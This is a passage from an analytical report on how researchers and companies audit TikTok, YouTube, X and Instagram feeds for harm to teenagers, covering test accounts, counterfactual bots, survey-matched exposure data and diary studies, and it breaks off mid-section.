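In its written reply to the 2023 findings, TikTok disputed some of Amnesty International's statements about data collection but did not criticise the test accounts. It wrote that dispersion, its limit on repetitive videos, already covered themes such as sadness and hopelessness, and that it was adding more mental-health topics. According to Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025), TikTok later pointed to its work with experts in children's health and to new prompts that encourage teenagers to limit their use. Amnesty answered that such tools leave children and parents to counteract the app's design.

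TikTok did not comment on the French findings before publication. It later rejected the method, saying it produced a predetermined outcome, according to Particle News' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens Into Self-Harm*. Amnesty had already acknowledged in the French report that its accounts might not fully represent real users. It argued that the tests show how the feed responds to watch time, which is known to be a key signal for TikTok, and whether TikTok's protections work.

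TikTok has a point, because an account that rewatches every sad video and skips everything else signals a preference for sad videos, and the mixed accounts of 2023 show how much the results depend on that rule. But dispersion was designed for exactly this situation. If an almost unbroken run of such videos was the predictable result, dispersion was not working for these accounts. The rule also did not determine how quickly the feed would change. The behaviour is less artificial than it may seem, since Nasca's real feed was also mostly sad or troubled videos.

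Amnesty's French branch took the findings to Arcom, the French media regulator, in a complaint under the DSA. Amnesty also wanted the European Commission, which has done its own testing, to include them in its investigation of TikTok. French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation on 4 November 2025, after members of parliament cited Amnesty's reports, among others, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*.

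### Cloning an account to test "not interested"

Amnesty's accounts only showed interest. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user wants to stop seeing a topic. They trained an account on one topic, copied its history onto several new accounts, and had each copy react differently. Because the copies started with the same history, any later difference between their feeds should come from their reactions or from chance. Two of the team had also helped with the French tests.

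The researchers made the copies by recording the data that the app sends to TikTok and replaying it from new accounts on simulated Android phones. To check the method, they compared one original with four copies and three accounts without a history. The copies' feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's, and all had far more videos on the topic than those of the accounts without a history.

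Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first, the account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in its feed while skipping the rest. In the second, some copies of the account skipped videos on the topic, while others watched each one and then tapped "not interested". In the third, half of the copies started watching the topic again and the other half carried on as before. The team counted a relapse when an account that had gone back to watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin. The team did five runs on each of three topics.

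| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of the trained feed | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Its share in an untrained feed | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which "not interested" beat skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after "not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In a preliminary test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that tapped "not interested", which was close to its share of an untrained account's feed. So the button works, at least for someone who taps it every time, but it is hard to find because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press.

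The relapses are harder to interpret. If a user starts watching cooking videos again, a feed that responds to viewing habits should show more of them. But for someone recovering from an eating disorder, watching diet videos again may be a symptom, and in 5 of 15 runs the renewed watching outweighed a preference stated over some 200 videos. The true number may be higher, because the test was strict. If the account that kept tapping the button received 10 videos on the topic, its twin had to receive about 25 for the run to count as a relapse.

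Kaplan and colleagues avoided content that promotes illegal or unethical behaviour, so they did not show that the button works equally well on videos about self-harm. Their accounts also simulated no other interest, whereas a real user who skips one topic will usually start watching another, which might push the first out of the feed sooner.

### Pairing minors with adults

Every account in Amnesty's studies had a declared age of 13, so neither study can show whether TikTok treats a 13-year-old differently from an adult. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran pairs of accounts with different declared ages to test whether TikTok obeys the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. One account in each pair had a declared age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, but both had the same gender, interest and hours online. The ban covers only advertisements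 that the platform is paid to promote, so it leaves out posts that a brand pays an influencer to make.

In December 2025 the team ran four pairs of accounts for an hour a day over ten days, through German internet connections. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked everything on their topic. A vision-language model then sorted the videos into formal advertisements, commercial posts that the creator had labelled, commercial posts without a label, and everything else. The team dropped the politics pair because the model classified its videos poorly. The other three pairs, whose topics were beauty, fitness and gaming, received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial.

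The minors received 28 formal advertisements between them (1.2% of their videos), while the adults received about 500 (11%). The team found no consistent sign that TikTok matched the minors' formal advertisements to their interests, but other commercial posts did match them closely. For the minor interested in beauty, 92% of these posts were about beauty, compared with 6% for the minors with other interests. Solarova and colleagues call this gap the profiling effect. It was 86 percentage points in this case and ranged from 84 to 93 across the three minors.

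They stress that this is five to eight times the effect for adults' formal advertisements. But that compares ordinary posts, which the feed ranks by interest, with advertisements that reach users by another route. The adults' effect for the same unpaid-for kinds of post was 60 to 87 points, which makes the minors' figures look less unusual. A better comparison would be the share of non-commercial videos that matched each account's topic. If that was also around 90%, the feed was treating hidden advertisements like any other video. Even so, a 16-year-old who lingers on beauty videos will get a stream of beauty marketing that the ban does not cover.

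Of the audits described here, this one came closest to testing compliance with a law, because the ban applies to what minors see, regardless of how it affects them.

### Where the numbers can mislead

Auditors invent how a test account behaves, whereas real teenagers like and share videos, get bored, change their minds, and have years of history on their phones. Auditors can make the behaviour more realistic by using bots that replay real people's histories, as researchers have done on YouTube.

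The number of videos can also make a study look larger than it is. The French results rest on 402 recommendations for each length of history, but these came from two accounts, and videos in one feed resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of videos, m is the number per account, and ρ is how strongly videos in the same feed resemble each other. If ρ were 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, the 402 videos would carry about as much information as 37 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 13% estimate would grow from 3 to 11 percentage points. Kaplan and colleagues also pool videos this way, but their fifteen runs reduce the problem somewhat, whereas the age audit had one minor account and one adult account per topic.

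TikTok's own experiments add to the uncertainty. In early 2022, one in ten accounts in the United States was in a holdout, a group kept on an old version of the algorithm. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three test accounts is in the holdout is 27% (1 − 0.9³). The auditor would not know, and might report the old version as the current one.

Labelling can miss harmful videos or flag harmless ones. In the 2023 sample, Amnesty International's term list missed slightly more than half of the videos that reviewers considered potentially harmful. The program would have skipped those videos, which signals disinterest, so the automated accounts probably received fewer of them than an attentive person would. False alarms matter more when a theme is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 videos concern self-harm and a classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 harmless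 videos, so most of the videos it flags are harmless.

Device use matters too. Solarova and colleagues used a desktop browser, while about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. Test accounts also run on phones that nobody else uses, but in some of the Kenyan focus groups that Amnesty held for its 2023 report, close to half of the pupils shared theirs. Escher and colleagues found that sharing a device across generations changed what YouTube recommended to Kyrgyz children, but moving from the capital to a village made little difference.

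Platforms may also detect the test accounts and could in principle show them less harmful content than real users see. TikTok disabled 9 of the 20 Kenyan accounts before the 2023 study ended, possibly because they hid their real location, which left only two of the accounts with a narrowing interest. Automated collection also breaks TikTok's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that the DSA permits it for research on systemic risks in the EU, but an auditor in Kenya cannot rely on that law.

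### An exposure without an outcome

More accounts and better labels would reduce many of these errors. But auditors would still learn only what a test account is shown, not whether it causes harm, because the account cannot be hurt. The persona's illness is only a rule about what to watch. A depressed 15-year-old and a trainee counsellor might watch the same videos for the same number of seconds, and the test account would represent both equally well, though only one may be at risk. The auditor also cannot tell how many real teenagers behave like the persona.

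Amnesty International tried to fill this gap with interviews. Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told its researchers that about 80% of his feed related to mental health when he felt low, and that sad videos kept coming after his mood had improved. Test accounts could not have provided this information. But the 80% is his estimate from memory, and Amnesty found many of its Filipino interviewees through mental-health organisations. It reached the French families through a group formed to support legal action against TikTok. The interviews therefore describe outcomes without measuring exposure, in people whom researchers sought out because they had already had problems.

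Both reports also compare their results with the 13% figure from Molly Russell's inquest. The figures are not comparable, because hers includes only posts she engaged with, while the tests count everything the feed offered. Amnesty treats 13% as enough to have contributed to her death, so the comparison makes the much higher shares in its tests look even more alarming.

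## Separating the recommender's influence from the user's choices on YouTube

A person who looks for troubling videos will see a lot of them under almost any ranking, and could find plenty through search alone, so a feed full of them doesn't show how much the recommender added. Online shops have the same problem. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes shoppers who open Amazon's page for winter gloves and click on a recommended hat. Counting clicks credits the recommender with every one of these, although some of the shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway.

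Ordinary test accounts can't separate the recommender's influence from the user's choices, because the auditor decides what they watch. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts that begin by copying a real person. They studied political videos, not health videos.

### Bots that begin as the same person

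The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The team picked 125 histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist, and 93 came from a small group (about 1% of all histories) with heavy far-right viewing. Each run had two phases:

1. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of one person's history, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four.
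2. One bot, the control, went on to watch that person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped imitating and took only what YouTube offered. One always played the top "up next" video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

The team scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. Zero is the average, positive scores lean right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. The main estimate is a difference:

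gap = average score of the control's videos − average score of the recommendation-only bot's videos

A positive gap means that the person chose videos further to the right than YouTube would have served. A negative gap means that YouTube would have taken them further right than they went themselves. Here are three invented users:

| | Own next 60 videos | Recommendations only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
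| User A, heavy far-right viewer | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| User B, centrist | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| User C, occasional political viewer | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

The mean gap is about +0.017, so an auditor who reports only the mean will say that the recommender has a moderating effect, even though it has the opposite effect on user C.

In the real experiment, with 1,304 runs by individual bots, the recommendation-only bots watched less partisan videos on average than the controls. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. Each far-right video watched in the first phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty widened it by between half and three quarters of a standard deviation. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots followed more of them. A separate test on far-left viewers gave similar results.

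A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to videos from a centrist's. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar matched that of a user with no far-right history, however long the earlier history was. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and they declined more slowly when the earlier history was longer. The homepage probably matters more for someone trying to stop watching a topic, because it recommends videos before they have chosen any.

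### What the gap leaves out

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap the user's preference, and in Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi calls it "an intrinsic preference of users". "Intrinsic" is too strong, because the control bot replays what a person watched on the ordinary YouTube, with its recommender running. *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025) reports that recommendations lead to 76% of the videos people watch there. If years of recommendations had shaped someone's taste, Hosseinmardi and colleagues would be counting the result as preference.

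The experiment compares people who choose their own videos with a program that plays whatever is recommended. It shows that people's choices took them further than passive viewing would have. Measuring the recommender's effect requires comparing what the same people would watch under different rankings, which the experiment can't do.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison on Twitter, using feeds that other researchers collected from 806 Americans in February 2023. It compares each person's algorithmic feed with the chronological feed they would have had at the same time. The accounts people saw were less sorted by party in the algorithmic feed, which fits the YouTube result. But this method compares only what Twitter offered at one moment, so it doesn't show how each feed would have changed the person's later choices.

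### A result about YouTube in early 2023

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their YouTube experiments in early 2023. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the change cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%, so they limit their conclusions to the years after 2019. Their viewing histories also exclude viewing on phones, and their bots went through several months of viewing in two or three days.

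Nobody seems to have repeated the design on a newer version of YouTube. Efstratiou and colleagues note that YouTube's data interface no longer offers the functions that made such studies practical. Some recent publications use older data. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), for example, covers the 2022 French presidential campaign, using bots with no viewing history, so there were no user choices to separate from the recommender's influence.

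*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication, though its data are from autumn 2020. In the study, 1,639 Americans browsed from their own YouTube accounts. Some clicked whatever interested them, while others followed a rule, such as always taking the second recommendation. Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other users only when they could choose freely, so choice again explains the difference. But the video on screen strongly predicted what YouTube recommended next, and the range of recommendations narrowed as people browsed. YouTube also steered users of all parties towards moderately conservative videos.

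Habib and Nithyanand tested emotions, which are more relevant to health. Their bots repeatedly chose, from about 20 recommendations, the video whose transcript scored highest for an emotion such as anger, while control bots chose at random. The anger-seeking bots' recommendations scored 90% to 271% higher for angry words than the controls' did, depending on the starting topic. Most of this difference came from the video on screen rather than from a feedback loop, since a signed-out viewer who opened the same videos got recommendations that scored slightly higher for anger than the bots' did.

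To isolate the effect of history, Habib and Nithyanand had every bot collect recommendations for the same set of videos. For news videos, the anger-seeking bots' recommendations were 14% angrier than the controls'. Recommendations to bots that had sought out grievance, a measure that includes words of sadness, did not differ significantly from the controls' on any reported topic. Counting words in transcripts is a crude way to detect mood, and it misses music and images. Still, the study offers only weak evidence that YouTube uses a sad viewer's history to keep recommending sad videos.

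### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, generalise the idea. They argue that a narrow feed can reflect the user's own tastes rather than a fault in the algorithm, as with an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when offered others. An auditor therefore has to change the algorithm's inputs to judge it.

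Write A(D, h) for the next recommendation, where h is the user's own history and D is the data on all users that trained the system. One metric, reachability, concerns what this user could have done differently:

reachability of item k = the highest probability of getting k that the user could achieve by changing at most B entries in h

Suppose someone whose feed is mostly about dieting wants gardening videos, which now have a 1% chance of coming next. If ten changes to their history can raise that to 30%, the user can steer the feed toward gardening, but if no set of ten changes can raise it above 2%, they have little control. For harmful material, an auditor would instead measure the lowest probability of a diet video that the user could achieve with ten changes. The tests of TikTok's "not interested" button measured something similar.

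The other metric, stability, concerns what other users do:

stability = the largest distance between A(D, h) and A(D′, h)

D′ is the training data after changes to at most B other users, while h stays the same. A high value means that the feed is unstable, since a few other users can alter it. The auditor must choose how to measure distance, because swapping one dog video for another changes the feed less than swapping it for a political video. Instability could matter for people recovering from an eating disorder if a small group of heavy viewers watches both recovery videos and videos that promote the illness, and the system learns to link the two.

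Outsiders can estimate reachability with copied accounts, although they can try only a few of the possible changes. Measuring stability requires retraining the recommender on altered data, which only the company can do. Both definitions cover only the next recommendation, so they leave out harm that builds up over hundreds of videos.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on X in November 2024, reported in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). They had a language model run 1,120 accounts as 14 American characters. Accounts with the same character followed the same rules but differed in the age, gender or location that X could see. Averaged over all characters, these signals had almost no clear effect. For individual characters, the effects went in different directions, and 26 of 252 were statistically significant,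 compared with about 13 expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues treat these individual effects as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

Their comparison of feeds is a clearer example of an average that masks a difference between subgroups. Toxic posts were 39% more common overall in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, but the increase was 80% for left-leaning characters, and there was no clear change for right-leaning characters.

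### From politics to illness

A feed can moderate someone's viewing and still show them a great deal of harmful material. For example, a recommender might take 70% of its videos from the user's established interests and 30% from popular videos, 2% of which are about dieting. If 80% of the videos a user chooses are about dieting, then about 57% of their feed will be too (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 2%), which would not reassure a doctor. By the YouTube method, this recommender still has a moderating effect, and the effect will look strongest for the heaviest viewers of diet videos, simply because the recommender mixes in popular videos.

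The YouTube study is less open to the objection that averages hide small groups, since it oversampled heavy partisans and found the greatest moderation among them. But it could have missed people like user C, whose own choices are mild. If the recommender led one centrist in a hundred toward more extreme videos, a random sample of 32 centrists would include no such person 72% of the time. Paul, in *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, estimates that YouTube has about 247 million regular American users, so even one in a thousand would be 247,000 people.

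For eating disorders, the best exposure data come from TikTok. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The patients' feeds contained disproportionately many videos that were about appearance, dieting or exercise, or that promoted eating disorders. The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* stresses that this difference was independent of what users had liked. The users' own behaviour could still be a cause, because patients may have watched such videos for longer without liking them. Separating the recommender's influence from the users' behaviour would take something like the YouTube design, with bots that copy patients' histories.

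Patients may also get videos they don't want. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) found that half of 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags contained elements that promote eating disorders. In the feeds of 42 patients, the number of recovery videos was closely correlated with the number of videos promoting the illness (a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for total use). Some patients may have sought out both kinds, but the same pattern would be expected if searching for help also brought up harmful videos. Several of the 17 young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) described that happening. The TikTok data showed no link between recovery videos and the severity of symptoms, though the sample was too small to detect a modest one.

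### Should a platform answer for demand it did not create?

One view is that platforms should be responsible only for the harm they add. It seems unfair to hold a company liable for harm that would have happened anyway, and asking it to decide which of its users' wishes are unhealthy invites it to treat adults like children. Restricting a feed may also achieve little if people look elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users replaced its conspiratorial content with content from other sources. They conclude that popular accounts of algorithmic manipulation are overstated, but not that platforms have no responsibility to reduce harm.

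Illness is the hardest case for this view, because satisfying a wish that is itself a symptom can make the illness worse even if the recommender did nothing to create it. Habib and Nithyanand argue that autoplay and endless scrolling encourage quick, low-effort choices, so some of the demand may not be a considered wish. *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about Brown and colleagues' results, compares platforms to fast-food chains that blame customers for overeating. It accepts personal responsibility as a reasonable but not absolute default, and puts the burden on the state to show that a restriction is necessary and proportionate.

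As with the example of lost sleep, the platform's effect depends on what its feed is compared with. Diet videos make up 57% of the feed, which is 23 percentage points less than the user would choose alone but 37 points more than under a design that caps them at 20%. The company will prefer the first comparison and the patient's family will prefer the second, and no experiment can show which to use. A duty to take reasonable care favours the second, at least where the company has good evidence that a user is at risk and a safer design would make the service only slightly worse for other users.

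Measuring the user's contribution still helps in choosing a remedy. If a feed is leading people to diet videos they would not have looked for, changing the ranking should help. If people search for the videos themselves, a chronological feed may change almost nothing, and limits on repetition or offers of support are more likely to help.

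## Instagram's surveys of teenagers matched to what they saw

Researchers can't learn how people feel from test accounts, so to connect exposure with an outcome they have to question real people and find out what those people saw. Griffiths and colleagues did this for TikTok users with and without eating disorders. A platform can do it on a much larger scale because it already has its users' viewing records.

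The company asks a sample of users how often they feel a certain way, draws a random sample of the posts each of them saw, and has people label those posts by theme. It then compares two groups:

gap = theme's share of the feed for users who often feel bad − its share for other users

The labellers should not know which group a feed belongs to, since people who expect a troubled feed tend to find one. Sampling saves much of the labelling and still gives a good estimate of the share. But it loses the order of the posts, so it cannot show whether similar posts came in long runs.

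### Body dissatisfaction and exposure

*Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (Reuters, 2025) disclosed that Meta used this design on Instagram. According to Deccan Chronicle's full text of the story, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. The researchers then hand-labelled a sample of what these teenagers saw over three months, looking for posts "adjacent" to eating disorders, meaning posts that prominently displayed certain parts of the body, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules allow such posts.

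For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, this material made up 10.5% of the posts they saw, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers and an average of 4.7% across all 1,149. A teenager who scrolls past 200 posts a day would see 21 of these posts at the 10.5% rate and about 7 at the 3.3% rate. The 223 were 19% of the sample, but they received 43% of the material if everyone in the study saw the same number of posts. They also saw more posts with mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering (27%, against 13.6% for their peers).

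The category is broad enough that a swimwear photo and a post about disordered eating can both count towards the 10.5%, and the reported figures do not separate them. Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers were not especially surprised, because Meta had built those tools to catch rule violations and had only recently begun work on a detector for this material. An auditor relying on Meta's moderation data would also have missed nearly all of it.

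Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer products. He pointed to Meta's plan to show minors content in line with PG-13 film ratings, and said the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw since July 2025. This claim is about exposure, and it is unclear whether "age-restricted" covers the body-focused posts in the study.

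Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, called its method robust. She said the research supports the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The percentages are consistent with that, but they don't separate posts that Instagram recommended from posts by accounts the teenagers followed. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation, since teenagers who felt bad might have been seeking out the material.

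### The 2021 survey of bad experiences

Instagram had run a much larger survey in the summer of 2021, based on its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Arturo Béjar (2023), a former Meta employee, told the US Senate that the framework was meant to help staff understand what users were going through. The company surveyed almost 240,000 people, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The method and many of the results are in Instagram's *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) Survey* (2024), an internal slide deck that became a court exhibit in January 2024.

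Each person answered five questions drawn at random from a list of 22. One of the 22 was whether other people's posts had ever made them feel worse about themselves. People could answer "yes" for the last seven days, "yes" for longer ago, or "no". Instagram then asked people with a recent bad experience where in the app it had happened, how often, what they had felt and for how long.

Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of others' posts. Boys of that age were more likely to say someone had bullied them (14.4%, against 8.6% of girls). *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article about Béjar, adds that 26% of users under 16 had witnessed hostility over race, religion or identity, and that 13% had received unwanted sexual advances. Meta had revised these figures down.

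In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The rate was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 and 17, and 31.2% at 45 and over. In a message to the company, Béjar wrote that 51% of users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in seven days. That description is too strong if the number comes from this survey, because the full list of 22 problems includes app crashes and too many advertisements. But more people would have reported a problem if Instagram had asked everyone about all 22.

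The ranking is not responsible for every problem on the list. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in private messages. Of those who had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, 31.9% had seen it in the feed or in Stories. An auditor of the recommender should concentrate on questions like the one about self-harm.

Meta's published figures gave a very different impression. Its public measure, prevalence, estimates how much content breaks the rules, as Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) explains. The Wall Street Journal article describes a "vast gap" between the low prevalence of problem content and what users reported. Part of such a gap arises because posts that make up a tiny share of views can still reach a large share of users. Suppose that 1 in every 2,000 posts people see breaks a rule (0.05%), and a teenager sees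 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week. If the offending posts are spread evenly, 65% of such teenagers will see at least one in a week (1 − 0.9995²¹⁰⁰).

Definitions probably account for much of the remaining gap. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts content that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, but the company allows people to discuss these subjects. The body-focused posts that filled a tenth of some teenagers' feeds would not count toward the prevalence figure. User complaints rarely made up for this. By Béjar's figures, people reported 1% of bad experiences and Meta removed the content in 2% of those cases, or one removal for every 5,000 bad experiences. In the same Wall Street Journal article, Stone denied that surveys and prevalence were in conflict and said Meta acted on both.

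Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has been more dismissive of surveys. In a March 2025 deposition, he said the company generally does not share survey results and called self-reports "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). What Meta knew from its own research later became an issue in a federal trial (Grasso, *What to know about Meta trial over youth mental health*, 2026).

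Mosseri has a point about some of the questions. People who say that posts made them feel worse cannot know how they would have felt without the posts. Only 67.5% of respondents reached the last question, which asked their age, so the age figures leave out about a third of the sample. This would matter even more if a regulator used such a survey to test compliance.

But Instagram also put some of BEEF's questions to a holdout group, which deals with much of this objection. According to the slides, "Without a control group, it's impossible to determine causality from our other signals." If people in both groups exaggerate or forget to the same degree, the errors largely cancel when an analyst compares the groups. Users with the current version of Instagram were less likely than the holdout group to have seen disturbing violent images or to have had trouble posting, but more likely to worry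 about their data. Instagram asked the holdout group only about problems that a team was then working on.

The company planned the sample to detect a difference of one percentage point. For a problem that affects 20% of users, the usual formula requires about 25,000 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each person answered 5 of the 22 questions, so each group needed roughly 110,000 people, or 220,000 in all, close to the number Instagram asked. The researcher also planned to compare the answers with a log of how much "negative experience content" each person had viewed that week. So in 2021 Instagram already had a control group, reported outcomes and a measure of exposure in one survey.

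### Did the feed or the distress come first?

The gap in Meta's later study could mean that the posts made teenagers unhappier with their bodies, that unhappiness led teenagers to see more of the posts, or both. Something else could also have caused both the unhappiness and the exposure.

Sex is an obvious third factor, since girls more often feel worse about themselves and may also see more fashion and fitness posts. In a group with equal numbers of girls and boys aged 13 to 15, the BEEF rates of 27.4% and 14.6% would make girls 65% of those who feel worse and 46% of the rest. If only girls saw body-focused posts, those who feel worse would see 1.4 times as much of the material as the rest, even if it affected nobody. In Meta's study the ratio was 3.2. A single yes-or-no trait could explain all of that only if it were at least 3.2 times as common among the teenagers who often felt bad as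 among the rest. Sex probably falls well short of that, but an existing eating disorder might reach it.

If the illness came first, this is reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome produces the exposure. Hartanto, Quek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?* that research on depression should consider it. Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design*, a guide for judges, that ranking systems treat even incidental pauses as preferences. A girl who dislikes her body may therefore only have to pause at a picture to get more like it. If the next pictures then make her feel worse, causation runs both ways.

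In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) tried to establish whether depression came before bad experiences of social media by giving 479 Dutch teenagers a depression questionnaire, then having them keep a diary for 100 days. The 81 with clinically significant symptoms spent about as long scrolling as the others but reported twice as much insecurity from it (average scores of 34.7 and 17.0). This is good evidence that depression comes with a worse experience of social media, though earlier use could have contributed to the depression. The team had no record of the posts, so the depressed teenagers may have seen harsher content or reacted more strongly to the same content. Meta's researchers did have the content, but could not tell whether what teenagers saw or how they felt came first.

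### Comparing teenagers with themselves

Another approach is to question the same person many times and compare their good and bad moments. Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and their colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have done this in a series of studies. Their statistical model is roughly

mood = the person's usual mood + b × social media use + everything else

Each teenager has their own b, which is negative if they tend to feel worse after using social media. The effect of a stable trait, such as sex or a long-standing illness, is already included in the person's usual mood, so it cannot create a false link between social media use and mood. A passing event still can, such as a quarrel that makes someone sad and also leads them to use social media.

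For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020), 63 Dutch teenagers answered six short surveys a day for a week. They rated their happiness from 1 to 7 and reported how long they had used their favourite apps in the past hour. On average, browsing made no difference to their mood, but the effect differed from one teenager to another. Later studies followed more people for longer. The most recent, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), uses the same 100-day diaries as the depression study.

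| Study and type of use | Felt better | Little or no difference | Felt worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 teenagers, one week: any browsing | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| The same study: minutes browsing Instagram | 17% | 74% | 9% |
| Three-week study, published 2024 | 26% | Nearly half | 28% |
| 479 teenagers, 100 days: total time on main apps | 11% | 24% | 64% |

Van der Wal and colleagues give several possible reasons why their result is so much more negative than the three-week study's. Their participants looked back on the whole day each evening, when bad moments may dominate memory or delayed effects may have appeared. Their data also include TikTok and YouTube, which the earlier comparison left out. Across well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, the effects were mostly or entirely negative for 71% of TikTok users, 67% of YouTube users and 51% of Instagram users, but only 7.5% of Snapchat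 users.

These percentages don't show how much worse people felt. The average effect on well-being was −0.08 in standardised units. Calculating roughly from the published spread of the answers, people were about one point less happy on a 100-point scale on days when they used social media for an hour and a half more than usual. The team counted any effect below −0.05 as negative, so a drop of less than one point could qualify. Some of the 64% may have suffered much more, but the percentage does not show how many.

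*Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* (Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski, 2025) challenges the percentages by reanalysing the one-week data to account for the uncertainty in each person's b, which is estimated from a few dozen answers. Only one of the 63 teenagers had a clearly non-negligible effect, and it was positive. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, so they don't show that those teenagers were unaffected.

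Vuorre and colleagues also estimated the shares for the wider population from the average effect (0.17 points on the seven-point scale) and its standard deviation between people (0.42). If effects follow a bell curve, about 23% of teenagers have an effect below −0.14, which they took as the smallest change a person would notice. The plausible range for that share is 8% to 39%. The share who feel worse could well be higher than the original 10%, but a week's data from one school is not enough to tell. They also object to the causal language, because nobody assigned the teenagers to use more or less social media.

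Even a well-measured effect may not last. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, followed 297 teenagers for two periods of three weeks, about six months apart. A teenager's average well-being in the first period predicted their average in the second (a correlation of 0.73), but the effect of social media on their well-being in the first period hardly predicted the effect in the second (0.11). Only 3% showed a negative effect in both periods. A Covid lockdown between the two periods may have lowered the second correlation, and noisy estimates would lower it too. Still, a company that identified its vulnerable users once and protected only them might soon be protecting the wrong people.

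All these studies measure time, which is a crude proxy for exposure because an hour of recovery videos counts the same as an hour of diet videos. That may be why a diary study with logged screen time, cited in the review *Connected but at Risk*, found no consistent link with body dissatisfaction, whereas Meta found a large gap when it looked at the posts.

### What repetition and random assignment would add

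Meta could combine the two methods by asking the same teenagers every month and sampling their feeds in between. Two equations would then separate the directions:

dissatisfaction next month = a × dissatisfaction now + b × exposure now

exposure next month = c × exposure now + d × dissatisfaction now

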